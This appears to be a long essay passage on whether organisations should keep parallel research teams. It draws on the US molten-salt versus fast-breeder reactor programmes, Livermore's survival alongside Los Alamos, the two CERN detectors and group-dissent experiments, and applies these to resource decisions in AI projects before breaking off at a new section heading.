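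Once the leadership moves people or compute because of its assessment, new evidence is no longer independent of that decision. Results from then on reflect both the approach and the resources it received, and in practice nobody knows how much each contributed. Independence can also fail before any resources move, if the people who run the front-runner choose the tests or write the assessment.

### Molten salt against the fast breeder

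According to Ramana (2022), American officials were interested in the fast breeder mainly because they expected uranium to run short. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the government's nuclear research, supported two main kinds. The fast breeder uses liquid sodium as its coolant and turns uranium-238 into plutonium. The molten-salt breeder dissolves its fuel in a hot liquid salt and turns thorium into uranium-233. Both plutonium and uranium-233 can fuel a reactor. Laboratories and companies across the country worked on the fast breeder, while almost all the molten-salt research took place at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Either group could have produced a breeder without the other, so the country had parallel teams as well as parallel routes.

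For a while Oak Ridge did well. MacPherson (1985), in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure*, recalls that a 1959 task force compared its molten-salt design with two other liquid-fuel reactors and judged it the most likely to prove technically feasible. The commission dropped the other two. In 1962 it recommended breeders to the president and described both the fast breeder and molten salt favourably. Supporters of the fast breeder immediately proposed a large programme. MacPherson, who had led the molten-salt work until 1960, says his colleagues thought it more prudent to wait until their experimental reactor had run successfully. That reactor ran from 1965 to 1969 and, by the commission's own account, met all its objectives. But by then the fast breeder needed so much money that nobody wanted to fund a competitor.

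By 1967 the fast breeder reactor was the Atomic Energy Commission's largest civilian power programme, according to *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009). In June 1971 President Nixon made it a national commitment, with a demonstration due by 1980. He told Congress it was "our best hope" for clean and economical energy, and the commission quoted that line in its economic case for the programme.

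The commission's reactor division, which was also responsible for the fast breeder, assessed molten salt in September 1972. The Atomic Energy Commission's *An Evaluation of the Molten Salt Breeder Reactor* (1972) raised several technical objections:

- The fuel salt had attacked the nickel alloy in the experimental reactor to a depth of about 0.2 millimetres, and neutrons made the alloy weaker. The experiment had lasted four years, but a power station would have to last thirty.
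- A large plant would produce about 2,400 curies a day of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, compared with 40 to 50 for a fast breeder. Tritium passes easily through hot metal and could escape with the steam.
- To breed fuel, the plant would have to clean its salt continuously while running. Oak Ridge had shown the basic chemistry only in the laboratory.
- Radioactive material would spread through the pumps and pipes, so workers would need remote tools for much of the maintenance.

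These were serious problems, and the experimental reactor, which produced 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity, was far smaller than a commercial plant of 2,250 megawatts. But the third objection, that nobody had demonstrated the cleaning process on a working reactor, was partly a result of the budget. Oak Ridge had shut its reactor down in December 1969 to free money for other development, including the cleaning process. Less than three years later, the commission listed the missing demonstration as a weakness of molten salt.

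The commission also wanted firm commitments from industry before going further. It recognised that companies were holding back partly because they had already committed to other reactors and molten salt was less advanced. It wrote that the same considerations affected government support, which in turn affected industry's interest. Each side therefore had a reason to wait for the other. Even so, a group of six industrial firms and fifteen utilities concluded in 1971 that the technology justified a demonstration plant, although they could not predict its performance with confidence. MacPherson says the commission ignored this support.

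The division was also stricter about the economics of molten salt than about those of the fast breeder. The commission's studies had consistently found that the expected benefits of the fast breeder were large enough to pay for a parallel breeder programme. The 1972 evaluation discounted this finding because it depended on speculative estimates of construction costs 15 or 20 years ahead. The criticism was fair, but it applied equally to the case for the fast breeder, which came from the same studies. Cochran and colleagues call these studies "remarkably optimistic".

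### Was money the reason?

The government was spending far more on the fast breeder than on molten salt.

| | Molten salt | Fast breeder |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | About $150 million by 1972, including aircraft reactors | About $1.8 billion by mid-1974 |
| Annual spending | $5 million in 1972 | $481 million in fiscal year 1975 |
| Proposed next step, 1972 | $350 million over 11 years | $699 million for the Clinch River plant |
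| Same step, 1974 estimate | About $720 million over 11 years | $1.7 billion |

According to official figures cited by Cochran, the federal government spent $682 million on the fast breeder from 1969 to 1972, an average of about $170 million a year. That average is 34 times the 1972 molten-salt budget.

In 1972, Oak Ridge requested $350 million for a demonstration molten salt reactor. That came to about $32 million a year, or 7% of what the fast breeder cost in 1975. The government could have afforded it, though the commission expected to spend up to $2 billion before any parallel breeder was ready for commercial use. According to Cochran and colleagues, the commission rejected the proposal partly because it wanted fewer breeder candidates and partly because a molten salt reactor would breed fuel slowly.

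In January 1973 the commission ordered Oak Ridge to stop the work, only four months after its own evaluation had concluded that solving the technical problems would require continued research. The programme restarted a year later, for reasons MacPherson says he does not understand, and the government closed it for good in 1976 "for budgetary reasons". Budget pressure may well have contributed, but the programme that survived was by far the larger one, so leadership consensus about the fast breeder probably explains more.

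This case fits the self-confirming sequence only in part. The official judgement came first, money and industrial interest followed it, and the lack of money then left gaps that counted against the second team. But Oak Ridge's results did not get worse. Its researchers found that the reactor's second salt loop could capture the tritium and that a small change in the fuel's chemistry could control the cracking. MacPherson wrote that the 1972 evaluation predated both solutions, and he did not believe anyone in government had assessed them since. He was defending work he had once led, and he admitted that large components were still in "a primitive state". Still, if he is right, the leadership's consensus harmed the second team mainly by leaving nobody with a reason to read its results.

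### The case for the commission

The commission had good reasons to prefer the fast breeder. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* points out that two American breeders cooled by liquid metal had already operated by the late 1960s, while no molten-salt reactor had ever bred fuel. Engineers were scarce, and many more of them knew how to handle solid fuel than liquid fuel. Speed also mattered if uranium was about to run out. According to the evaluation, a molten-salt breeder would take 22 years to double its fuel, which would have been slow for a rapidly growing industry.

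Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Both of those early fast breeders had suffered partial meltdowns, in 1955 and 1966. The expected uranium shortage rested on demand forecasts that turned out to be far too high. In 1974 the commission projected that American nuclear capacity would reach about 2,000 gigawatts by 2008, but the actual figure for 2008 was about 100.

As the forecasts fell, so did the need for any breeder. The cost estimate for Clinch River, the demonstration plant in Tennessee, passed $4 billion in 1983, and Congress ended its funding that October. Worry about the spread of plutonium had also turned President Carter and others against the project. Keeping molten salt as a backup might have helped with the plutonium problem, since it could breed from thorium instead, but it would not have helped with cheap uranium, which removed the need for either breeder. Oak Ridge's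 design could also have worked as an ordinary reactor without breeding, and a 1970 estimate put its construction cost within 1% of a conventional reactor's, but nobody built one to test this.

Choosing the fast breeder in the late 1960s therefore seems reasonable, more so than later refusing to reconsider it. GAO reported in 1975 that the commission had dropped plans for all but one demonstration plant, which made that plant very important to the program. By 1980 the Department of Energy, which had taken over the work, had postponed commercial fast breeders from 1986 to about 2020. It still planned to withdraw from a gas-cooled breeder that GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* described as the only remaining nuclear alternative. The 34-year delay should at least have led the department to reconsider the alternatives.

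### Dissent in small groups

The commission could have asked someone to argue for molten salt whenever it reviewed its breeder policy. This would have cost almost nothing compared with a second team. Psychologists have tested how well an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, substitutes for someone who really disagrees.

*How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be three other people. The researchers had written all the other people's arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed as well or argued for a high figure, sometimes sincerely and sometimes in a role the researchers had supposedly assigned. The dissenter's arguments were word for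 word the same whether the dissent was presented as sincere or assigned, so any difference between those two conditions had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. Their follow-up measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Some participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed, which might have made the role more convincing, but the sincere dissenter still did better than every version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth said in an interview for Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that you can't really argue with someone who is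 only playing a part.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used more realistic participants, 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, others included a minority that sincerely disagreed, and half of the groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement countered this better than the assigned role did. Assigned criticism can still help. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared two formal methods in 25 groups and found that a devil's advocate led to better planning assumptions than a structured debate, although the groups took longer. But they did not compare either method with sincere dissent.

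Leaders can also miss evidence that none of them is trying to suppress. Psychologists call one such situation a hidden profile. Suppose three leaders are choosing between two teams, and all three know the front-runner's four strengths. The second team has six strengths, but each leader knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each leader sees four strengths against two and prefers the front-runner, although together they know enough to prefer the second team.

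Groups handle hidden profiles badly. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave group members the same preferences and paid them for choosing well, which removed any motive to hold information back. The groups still chose the worse option most of the time. Jarrett (2009) reports on an analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people, which found that groups spent most of their time on information everybody already had. They did better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of judgement, and choosing between research teams is mostly a matter of judgement. Letting the second team speak may not be enough. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making* (2016), which examined hidden profiles in product development, found that whether decision-makers used the information mattered more than whether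 somebody shared it.

These results apply best to the meeting where a few leaders decide a team's future, and much less to the months before and after it. The participants had no careers at stake, while a researcher who contradicts the head of a project may lose a promotion, so real dissent is probably harder to voice than dissent in a laboratory. However, a large organisation has written reports, outside reviewers and time to check a claim, which a group of three strangers lacks. It can also let the dissenters build something. A working model is harder to dismiss than an opinion, which is perhaps the best argument for keeping a second team instead of appointing a critic. The experiments do not test that argument, because nobody in them built anything. Nemeth also measured thoughts and proposals, which may improve without leading to a better decision.

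### Enough evidence to close a team

Leaders who agree on one approach are probably right most of the time, since most research ideas fail and people who have watched one closely can often tell whether it will. Los Alamos was right to drop the plutonium gun, which freed people to work on implosion. Agreement among experts is not conclusive, and the government set up a second weapons laboratory in 1952 against the advice of its leading scientific advisers. But a project that keeps every team someone sincerely defends will never have enough people on its best work.

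Leaders also find it hard to stop projects they have championed. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, defines it as the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even intensify it. Clinch River looks like an example. The government and its partners had spent about $1.7 billion on the plant by the time Congress stopped it. In *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, Sokolski (2019) argues that facts and arguments rarely decide whether officials start or abandon such projects. Leaders who make it too hard to close teams could end up keeping teams that were a mistake as well as useful backups.

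A leadership consensus that is right 90% of the time can justify refusing teams another year of full funding without justifying closing them untested. For example, leaders might want to close ten teams and be right about nine of them, while the tenth would be worth 60 if it continued. Funding all ten for another year at 10 each would cost 100 to save 60. If a test costing 3 per team could identify the good one, the leaders would spend 30 to save the same 60.

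The best evidence for closing a team is a result that more resources would not change. For example, a larger budget for the plutonium gun group would not have changed the plutonium's properties. Few AI results are likely to be that clear. The next best evidence is that a team missed a milestone the leadership had set in advance, even though it still had the people and compute it had been promised. A low score from a team that has already lost half its compute should count for much less.

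The choice of assessor also matters. For the 1959 reactor review, the Atomic Energy Commission put the heads of competing programmes on the task force, alongside engineers from industry and the utilities. In 1972 it had the division running the fast breeder assess the molten salt reactor. A project could copy the 1959 arrangement and add a rule, missing from the 1972 evaluation, that solving a listed objection automatically leads to a new review. The rule would help only if the team kept enough staff to work on the objections.

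Unlike the commission, an AI project can give both teams the same amount of compute for one trial run and compare the models. This removes most of the effect of earlier cuts, but not that of losing good researchers. The trial would have to be large enough to predict full-scale results. If the leaders will not fund a trial of that size, they should at least admit that they are closing the team on their own judgement, and record what result would have changed their minds.

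## Second teams kept as a check: Livermore and the two large detectors at CERN

In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission's leading scientific advisers agreed that the United States did not need a second nuclear weapons laboratory. The commission opened one anyway in September 1952, at Livermore in California, and its first three nuclear tests failed. Livermore survived both the consensus against it and these early failures, and it still designs warheads. It was founded to compete with Los Alamos, and checking Los Alamos's work became the main reason to keep it only after American nuclear testing stopped in 1992. At CERN, by contrast, physicists planned from the start for two large detectors that could check each other's discoveries.

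### How Livermore opened

The advisers belonged to the commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists that Oppenheimer chaired until 1952. They feared that a second laboratory would take scarce physicists from Los Alamos. Edward Teller, who thought Los Alamos was too slow in developing the hydrogen bomb, wanted a rival laboratory. The Air Force supported him and talked of setting up its own.

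Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls this familiar story partisan and incomplete, and draws attention to less famous events. Hacker was Livermore's own historian, so he had loyalties too. In December 1951 Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, approached Ernest Lawrence about a second laboratory near Berkeley. Lawrence already had a site, an empty naval air station at Livermore that the commission had acquired in 1950 for a giant particle accelerator he wanted to build. He also had people with some experience, because a Berkeley group had measured the temperature of burning fusion fuel during a nuclear test in the Pacific in May 1951.

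Lawrence could therefore offer a small branch of his Berkeley laboratory, which would initially cost much less than a new institution. Sponsors got Livermore opened partly by making it look too small to be worth opposing. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, had been the leading opponents of a second laboratory, and both later testified that the young Berkeley physicists and the ready-made site had helped change their minds.

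Livermore started with 123 people, about 50 of whom were still at Berkeley, and a projected budget of $600,000. Herbert York, a 30-year-old former student of Lawrence's, ran it. In his first plan, Livermore would mainly help Los Alamos measure its tests and would contribute some longer-range ideas. It could not have finished a weapon by itself under that plan, so it was not a parallel team. But neither the commission nor the University of California, which managed both laboratories, put much effort into defining the mission, and Livermore was soon designing its own devices.

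### Three failed tests

The table gives the yields in kilotons, each equal to the explosion of a thousand tons of TNT.

| Test | Date | Expected yield | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 31 March 1953 | 1.5–3 | About 0.2 |
| Ray | 11 April 1953 | 0.5–1 | About 0.2 |
| Koon | 7 April 1954 | About 1,000 | 110 |

The Ruth and Ray tests, both in Nevada, used a compound of uranium and hydrogen to try to make a bomb with less uranium. Los Alamos had studied this idea during the war and dropped it. Ruth's explosion was so weak that part of its steel tower was left standing. *Koon*, an unsourced post on a physics history blog, quotes the response of Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos: "Where are the new ideas?"

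Koon was a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion is supposed to ignite fusion fuel. Los Alamos had designed the atomic part, which worked, but the fusion fuel added little to the explosion. Livermore then asked to cancel its other test in the series.

Los Alamos had also predicted its yields badly. It expected 4,000 to 8,000 kilotons from the largest device in the same series and got about 15,000, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the yield. Fallout burned people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. But the mistake hurt Los Alamos's standing as a weapons laboratory much less than Koon hurt Livermore's, because a bomb that is too powerful still shows that the design works.

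Some of Livermore's trouble came from its position as the second laboratory. *Warhead politics* (Francis, 1995), a doctoral thesis on the competition between Livermore and Los Alamos, identifies an informal mandate against duplicating each other's work. Livermore therefore had a reason to avoid designs that Los Alamos already knew how to make. John von Neumann, by then a member of the General Advisory Committee, complained that Livermore's objective was essentially "to do something more risky than Los Alamos". A team with that job will fail more often, so three failures are weaker evidence of incompetence than they would be for the front-runner. Such a team is also less likely to repeat the front-runner's mistakes.

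### What the critics proposed

According to *Koon*, influential people in Washington would gladly have shut Livermore down in 1954, and one more failed test might have given them an excuse. The surviving records suggest the threat was less dramatic.

The General Advisory Committee (1954) met in New Mexico from 12 to 15 July, three months after the Koon test, and its minutes record the members' private discussion of Livermore. They praised Teller's account of why the Koon bomb had failed. Isidor Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman, thought the laboratory had very capable people but was not using them well. Another member, James Fisk, was willing to endorse its work on small weapons but worried more about Teller's idea for a 10,000-megaton bomb, which Rabi dismissed as an advertising stunt.

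Rabi did say there was "something very amateurish" in the way Livermore had set its objectives for small weapons. Nobody there had studied how the armed forces would fight a war or what their aircraft and rockets could carry. He also complained that the laboratory had no responsibility for any necessary part of the weapons programme. But he wanted to give it a clear job, different from that of Los Alamos. He thought Livermore's main problem was that it had no real director, and that with one it could become very effective. The members decided that their weapons subcommittee would have to study the laboratory before they could make detailed recommendations.

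On 16 July the General Advisory Committee sent a summary letter to Lewis Strauss, who now chaired the commission. The committee mentioned "a certain concern" about Livermore's programme but made no specific suggestion about the programme itself. It did propose a full-time director, who might make the programme crisper and help Livermore share weapons work with Los Alamos more effectively.

The members expected privacy, so the minutes are fairly good evidence that nobody at the meeting proposed closure. That same week they refused to let the commission's own staff read their minutes, so that members could keep speaking frankly. The declassified copy has deletions, but most of them seem to cover weapon designs and yields.

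Bradbury wanted more than a new director. *Koon* reports that he wrote to the commission to suggest once again that Livermore be subordinate to Los Alamos in weapon design, because "brilliant new ideas have not appeared". *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, part of the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, lists a letter from Bradbury dated 22 September 1954, which is probably the same one.

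*Koon* also claims that Rabi called Livermore's effort in the Pacific tests amateurish and wanted to limit the laboratory to a supporting role. The July minutes contradict at least part of this. In them, Rabi applied the word to objectives for small weapons, and he wanted Livermore to have more responsibility. He may have said something harsher at another meeting. *Koon* says he also started a legal inquiry into how Berkeley had become involved in weapons at all. Hacker cites a lawyer's memo on that question from 29 April 1954, so some such inquiry existed within weeks of the failed test, whether or not Rabi started it.

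The records therefore document ridicule, criticism of how Lawrence ran the laboratory, and a proposal for a narrower mission. Neither the July minutes and letter nor Hacker's history mentions a formal proposal to close the laboratory, although Lawrence may well have feared one. Bradbury's plan could still have ended Livermore as a parallel team. The laboratory would have kept its name, its site and probably much of its staff, but Bradbury, who directed the competing team, would have decided what it designed. His plan was close to York's original plan of 1952.

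He did not get it. The committee had asked for a full-time director, and seven weeks later, on 2 September 1954, Lawrence told the commission that York would take the title. When the General Advisory Committee met again in November, the index to its minutes had no entry for Livermore's difficulties. A general told the members that Bradbury and York had discussed three tests that might duplicate each other, and that both wanted to go ahead with all of them. By then the committee's weapons subcommittee also included Edwin McMillan, a physicist from Lawrence's laboratory. His membership may have made a hostile study less likely, though the minutes do not show that it did.

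### The warhead for Polaris

While Lawrence, Teller and York were ill in 1954, two young physicists, Harold Brown and John Foster, took over the weapons programme and moved away from Teller's designs. Foster's group worked on linear implosion, which squeezes a long piece of nuclear material into a more compact shape, allowing a narrower weapon. In December 1954 the committee still considered the method "interesting but somewhat problematical". Linear implosion gave Livermore its first successful test, Tesla, on 1 March 1955, with a yield of 7 kilotons.

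Livermore established itself through its work for the Navy. In the summer of 1956, a study group on undersea warfare met at Nobska, on the Massachusetts coast. The Navy wanted to launch missiles from submarines, but existing hydrogen bombs were too heavy for a missile of convenient size. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, York had told the commission a few days earlier that Livermore was close to a small, light hydrogen bomb. Teller promised the meeting a one-megaton warhead within about five years. The Los Alamos representative thought half that yield was more realistic.

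The Navy preferred Teller's offer, and its Polaris missile went to sea with Livermore's warhead, the W47, in November 1960. The first version yielded about 600 kilotons, closer to Los Alamos's estimate than to Teller's. In the mid-1960s inspectors found that a safety device could jam, and by some estimates three quarters of the warheads of one version would not have exploded. By then Livermore's position was secure. Its sponsors had judged the lab on its success in delivering a warhead, years before they knew how reliable the warhead was.

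Competition also shifted power from the laboratories to the armed services, their customers. In January 1958 Bradbury complained that the military would once never have dreamed of telling Los Alamos what size or yield of bomb to build. "We told them!" he wrote. Now the military gave the instructions, and he feared that Los Alamos would become a factory for whatever the customer wanted. Giving such instructions was presumably easier for a service that could take its business to the other laboratory. This was good for the Navy, but it may also have encouraged the services to order more kinds of nuclear weapon than the country needed.

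### What kept it open in 1954

Polaris and the test of March 1955 both came too late to explain how Livermore survived 1954. Technical success can explain only why the laboratory later became hard to close.

Powerful sponsors are a better explanation. Livermore had Lawrence, Teller, Murray, the Air Force and supporters of competition in Congress. Strauss also backed Teller's effort to interest the Army in Livermore's small weapons. But sponsorship did not save the giant accelerator on the same site. Lawrence backed it too, and the commission still ended it in August 1952, a month before the weapons laboratory opened. The accelerator was supposed to make bomb material in case foreign uranium ran out. Then prospectors found large deposits on the Colorado plateau, and new reactors promised to make the material more cheaply. The weapons laboratory had a much vaguer purpose, so no single discovery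 could make it unnecessary.

Separate management mattered because it left Bradbury with no authority over Livermore. He could write letters to the commission, but he could not reassign York's physicists. Both laboratories worked for the same commission and the same university, but they had separate sites and their directors answered to different people. In a merged project, one research chief might well control both teams, and they would have to follow a letter like Bradbury's.

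Growing budgets made it easier for the commission to ignore him. By its second anniversary, Livermore had well over a thousand staff, and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Hacker finds that the early failures hardly affected this growth. Bomb material was also becoming plentiful, and the committee's July letter described a transition "from scarcity to relative abundance". The commission could keep Livermore going without taking money or material from Los Alamos, so a critic who thought Livermore's work was poor had less to gain by stopping it.

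The Army and later the Navy became customers of Livermore, and they cared more about getting a particular weapon than about which laboratory had the better reputation. In 1954 the Army's interest was only beginning. It may have helped the sponsors' case, but it was probably not enough on its own to save the laboratory.

Soviet competition explains the growing budgets better than it explains the second team. A country that feared falling behind could have spent the same money on expanding Los Alamos, and Bradbury could have argued that putting everyone under one experienced director would produce better bombs sooner. The most plausible account of 1954 is that Bradbury did not control the decision because the second team was managed separately, and that sponsors and plentiful money gave the commission little reason to agree with him.

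### When testing stopped

By 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed, weapons budgets had fallen, and the armed services were not ordering new warheads. The United States had carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. The Energy Department asked a panel led by Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, to review all its laboratories, and the panel reported in February 1995.

The Galvin report recommended moving much of Livermore's weapons work elsewhere, without closing the laboratory. Livermore would give up its work on nuclear materials over about five years. It would also hand over direct support for the weapons in service once conditions, including progress towards a test ban, allowed. It would keep enough design expertise to study foreign weapons and, for several years, to review Los Alamos's work while the government developed another way to check it. This was a clearer threat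 than anything in the records of 1954. The panel accepted that someone had to check Los Alamos but saw a full second design laboratory as a temporary way of doing so.

In September 1995 President Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts. He said their continued vitality was essential to confidence in the weapons. This was reasonable, because if nobody could explode a warhead to see whether it still worked, the government had to rely on expert judgement, and two groups of experts seemed safer than one.

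Clinton also had political reasons for keeping Livermore. A month earlier he had committed to a complete test ban, and he needed the laboratories' directors to tell the Senate that they could maintain the weapons without testing. Cutting one of those laboratories in the same year would have been awkward. Livermore was also in California, which had 54 electoral votes, and an election was a year away. Because the technical and political reasons both favoured keeping Livermore, its survival does not show that the need for an independent check would have been enough on its own.

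Separate management and strong sponsors, which had helped Livermore in 1954, were still in place in 1995, but the growing budget and the Soviet rival were gone. This makes budget growth look less necessary than it did in 1954. But by 1995 Livermore was a large and experienced institution, which is harder to close than a two-year-old branch laboratory.

### From competing to checking

During the testing era, Los Alamos and Livermore routinely competed to design new warheads, each supported by its own branch of Sandia. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (National Academies Press, 2015) explains that extensive reviews of weapons already in service were less frequent and less formal in those years, mainly because designers could rely on nuclear tests. After testing stopped, the laboratories turned to questioning each other's work, testing components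 and comparing computer models.

A Livermore physicist reviewing a Los Alamos warhead understands warhead design in a way that is hard to learn from an inspection manual. Each laboratory also has its own simulation software, so an error in one program may not appear in the other's results. But their reviews are not fully independent, because both rely on much the same record of past nuclear tests. If that record contains no sign of some effect of ageing, both laboratories may fail to look for it.

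Checking can also produce false alarms. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead for submarine missiles, at the end of the Cold War. They judged it unsafe and advised against building it, which people at Los Alamos took as an insult. The magazine says they were wrong, but that may be too simple, since in 1990 a separate panel under the physicist Sidney Drell also raised concerns about the W88, whose ordinary high explosive sits close to the missile's fuel. Either way, a leadership that keeps a second team to find faults has to pay someone to sort real faults from mistaken ones, and has to expect some bad feeling.

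The rivalry can also help outsiders. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studies the weapons laboratories, told the magazine that his best source on problems with Livermore's giant fusion laser was people at Los Alamos. A testing group inside Livermore might know as much about the laser but would have less reason to tell him.

The competition to build weapons has largely disappeared. The two laboratories competed once more in the mid-2000s, to design a replacement warhead that the government could certify without a nuclear test. Livermore's design won in 2007, but Congress cut off funding later that year, before anyone had built it. Since then the government has generally assigned each project to one laboratory. For example, Livermore received the W87-1 for land-based missiles, and Los Alamos received the W93 for submarines.

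The 2015 study found that peer review was healthy but design competition was not. No competition since the early 1990s had taken both laboratories as far as a prototype. The study recommended a series of contests ending in built prototypes, none of which would enter the stockpile. The concern was that someone who only reviews designs never has to discover that a part is impossible to manufacture or that two components don't fit together, and that after twenty years the people who remember such problems have begun to retire. In the same year, Congress created a programme to exercise these skills.

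Livermore also lost some of its ability to work alone. By 2012 the government had removed most of the plutonium from Livermore, and heavy plutonium work now goes to Los Alamos and other sites. The Galvin report's proposal on nuclear materials was thus partly carried out, 17 years later and with little public attention. Livermore still has thousands of weapons staff, its own computers and current projects. But the number of laboratories, which was two in 1990 and is two today, doesn't reflect most of the change.

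A second team kept as both a backup and a check gradually loses practice at making its own product if it spends its time reviewing someone else's. Eventually it becomes a poor backup, and perhaps a worse reviewer too.

### Two detectors on one accelerator

CERN's Large Hadron Collider collides beams of protons in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. ATLAS and CMS are its two general-purpose detectors, which study every kind of result from these collisions. In 1992 physicists proposed four such detectors, but there was money for only two. Two of the groups merged to form ATLAS, and CERN's reviewers accepted CMS and rejected the fourth proposal. In this down-selection, the leadership decided in advance to stop at two, because a single experiment could not confirm its own discoveries.

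The reviewers also wanted the two detectors to work differently. Physicists express particle masses in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and a proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV.

| | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | A central magnet with huge separate magnets around it | One very strong central magnet |
| Size | 46 metres long, 7,000 tonnes | 21 metres long, 14,000 tonnes |
| Main material for measuring electrons and light | Liquid argon | Lead tungstate crystals |
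| Strength of Higgs signal, 4 July 2012 | 5.0 sigma | 4.9 sigma |
| Mass in the published discovery paper, 2012 | 126.0 GeV | 125.3 GeV |

On 4 July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle that looked like the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted in 1964. Physicists usually require 5 sigma for a discovery, a signal so strong that random fluctuations alone would produce it about once in 3.5 million tries. CMS was just short of this on the day, but the two collaborations used different equipment and separate analyses, and their measurements of the particle's mass agreed to within 1%. That agreement was much more convincing than a slightly stronger signal from one detector would have been.

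A high sigma guards against chance fluctuations but not against faulty equipment. In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy that received neutrinos from CERN, reported that they seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about 6 sigma. Its members later found a loose optical fibre in their timing system. ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, measured neutrinos from the same beam and found no such effect. A second team is most useful for catching this kind of error, because more data from the first team's equipment would not reveal it.

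Two detectors can still show the same false signal. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about what new particle might explain the excess. By August 2016, it had disappeared from both experiments as they collected more data. Neither collaboration had claimed a discovery, so the check worked, but many physicists had treated the agreement between two weak signals as stronger evidence than it was.

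The detectors also depend on the same accelerator. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round the ring, a faulty electrical connection between two of its magnets caused an explosive helium leak. Neither detector had any high-energy collisions to study until the machine restarted 14 months later.

### Why CERN could keep both

ATLAS and CMS are unusually independent for parallel teams. Each has about 3,000 scientists, who mostly work for universities and national laboratories, and each elects its own leaders. Funding agencies in dozens of countries paid for the detectors, and CERN contributed a fifth or less of the construction cost of each. If CERN's director-general decided that ATLAS was better, he could not move a professor in Wisconsin from one team to the other or spend an Italian agency's money elsewhere. He could refuse a detector a place on the accelerator, but he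 would then have to justify the decision to the governments that had paid for it.

A second detector also takes very few protons from the first. Each bunch in the ring holds about 100 billion protons, and only a few dozen collide when two bunches cross. The rest carry on to the next crossing point, so the same beams serve both detectors at once, whereas two AI teams cannot share processors this way.

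The second detector also added only about a tenth to the project's planned cost. CERN originally capped the cost of each detector at 475 million Swiss francs, while the accelerator cost more than 4 billion. By contrast, a second full-scale training run could nearly double an AI project's training bill.

Physicists still had reason to run both detectors after finding the Higgs boson, because they wanted to measure the particle precisely and look for others. In 2015 the two collaborations combined their data to obtain a more accurate mass for the Higgs than either had alone. Both have since been preparing upgrades for a more intense beam. Neither is a permanent second team as Livermore once was, because their funders do not generally regard either as the favourite. CERN is therefore good evidence about how to organise independent checking, but weaker evidence about what happens to a team that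 has fallen behind.

### Protections these cases suggest

Livermore and the CERN detectors lasted under very different conditions. Some of the arrangements that seem to have helped could be written into the charter of a merged project:

- An outside employer or funder. This is the strongest protection at CERN, because the people who might prefer one detector do not control the salaries at the other.
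- A director who does not report to the front-runner. It kept Bradbury's proposal for Livermore from becoming an order.
- Several sponsors or customers with different interests. Livermore could turn to the Army and the Navy when its reputation among scientists was poor. A single sponsor is riskier, as the F136 showed when Congress stopped voting for its money.
- A checking duty that continues after the front-runner succeeds. It gave Livermore a purpose when nobody wanted new warheads, and it needs access to the other team's work as well as separate tools for examining it.
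- Regular practice at the whole job. The 2015 study recommended prototypes because review alone had not kept all the laboratories' design skills in use.
- A supply of the scarcest resource that does not come out of the front-runner's share. Livermore had this while budgets grew, and the detectors have it because of how particle beams work.

The last of these would be the hardest to reproduce with a fixed supply of compute. A charter can guarantee the second team a share, but that share would still leave less for the rest of the project. The evidence for separate employers and directors is better, since both cases had some version of them. However, both also had plenty of support for other reasons.

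### The teams nobody remembers

Livermore and the CERN detectors are easy to study because they lasted. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) opens its seventieth-anniversary history by promising stories that begin with "the first nuclear test failure". An early failure is a good place to start when there are seven decades of later work to describe. A laboratory that closed after its third failed test would have left few records and no institution to publish its history.

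Two surviving teams are not enough to estimate how often second teams survive. Even if someone had picked them at random from all second teams in history, a true survival rate of only 22% would produce two survivors about one time in twenty, and they were not picked at random. A fair estimate would need a list of teams drawn up when they started, including those that merged, shrank or closed within a few years, and no such list seems to exist.

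Some of the missing cases had the same protections. The Superconducting Super Collider, an even larger accelerator under construction in Texas, was also to have two general-purpose detectors. Their collaborations, SDC and GEM, had separate members and different designs, and would have checked each other's discoveries much as ATLAS and CMS do. In October 1993 Congress cancelled the accelerator, and both teams lost the machine they had planned to share.

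## What has happened to parallel teams inside AI companies

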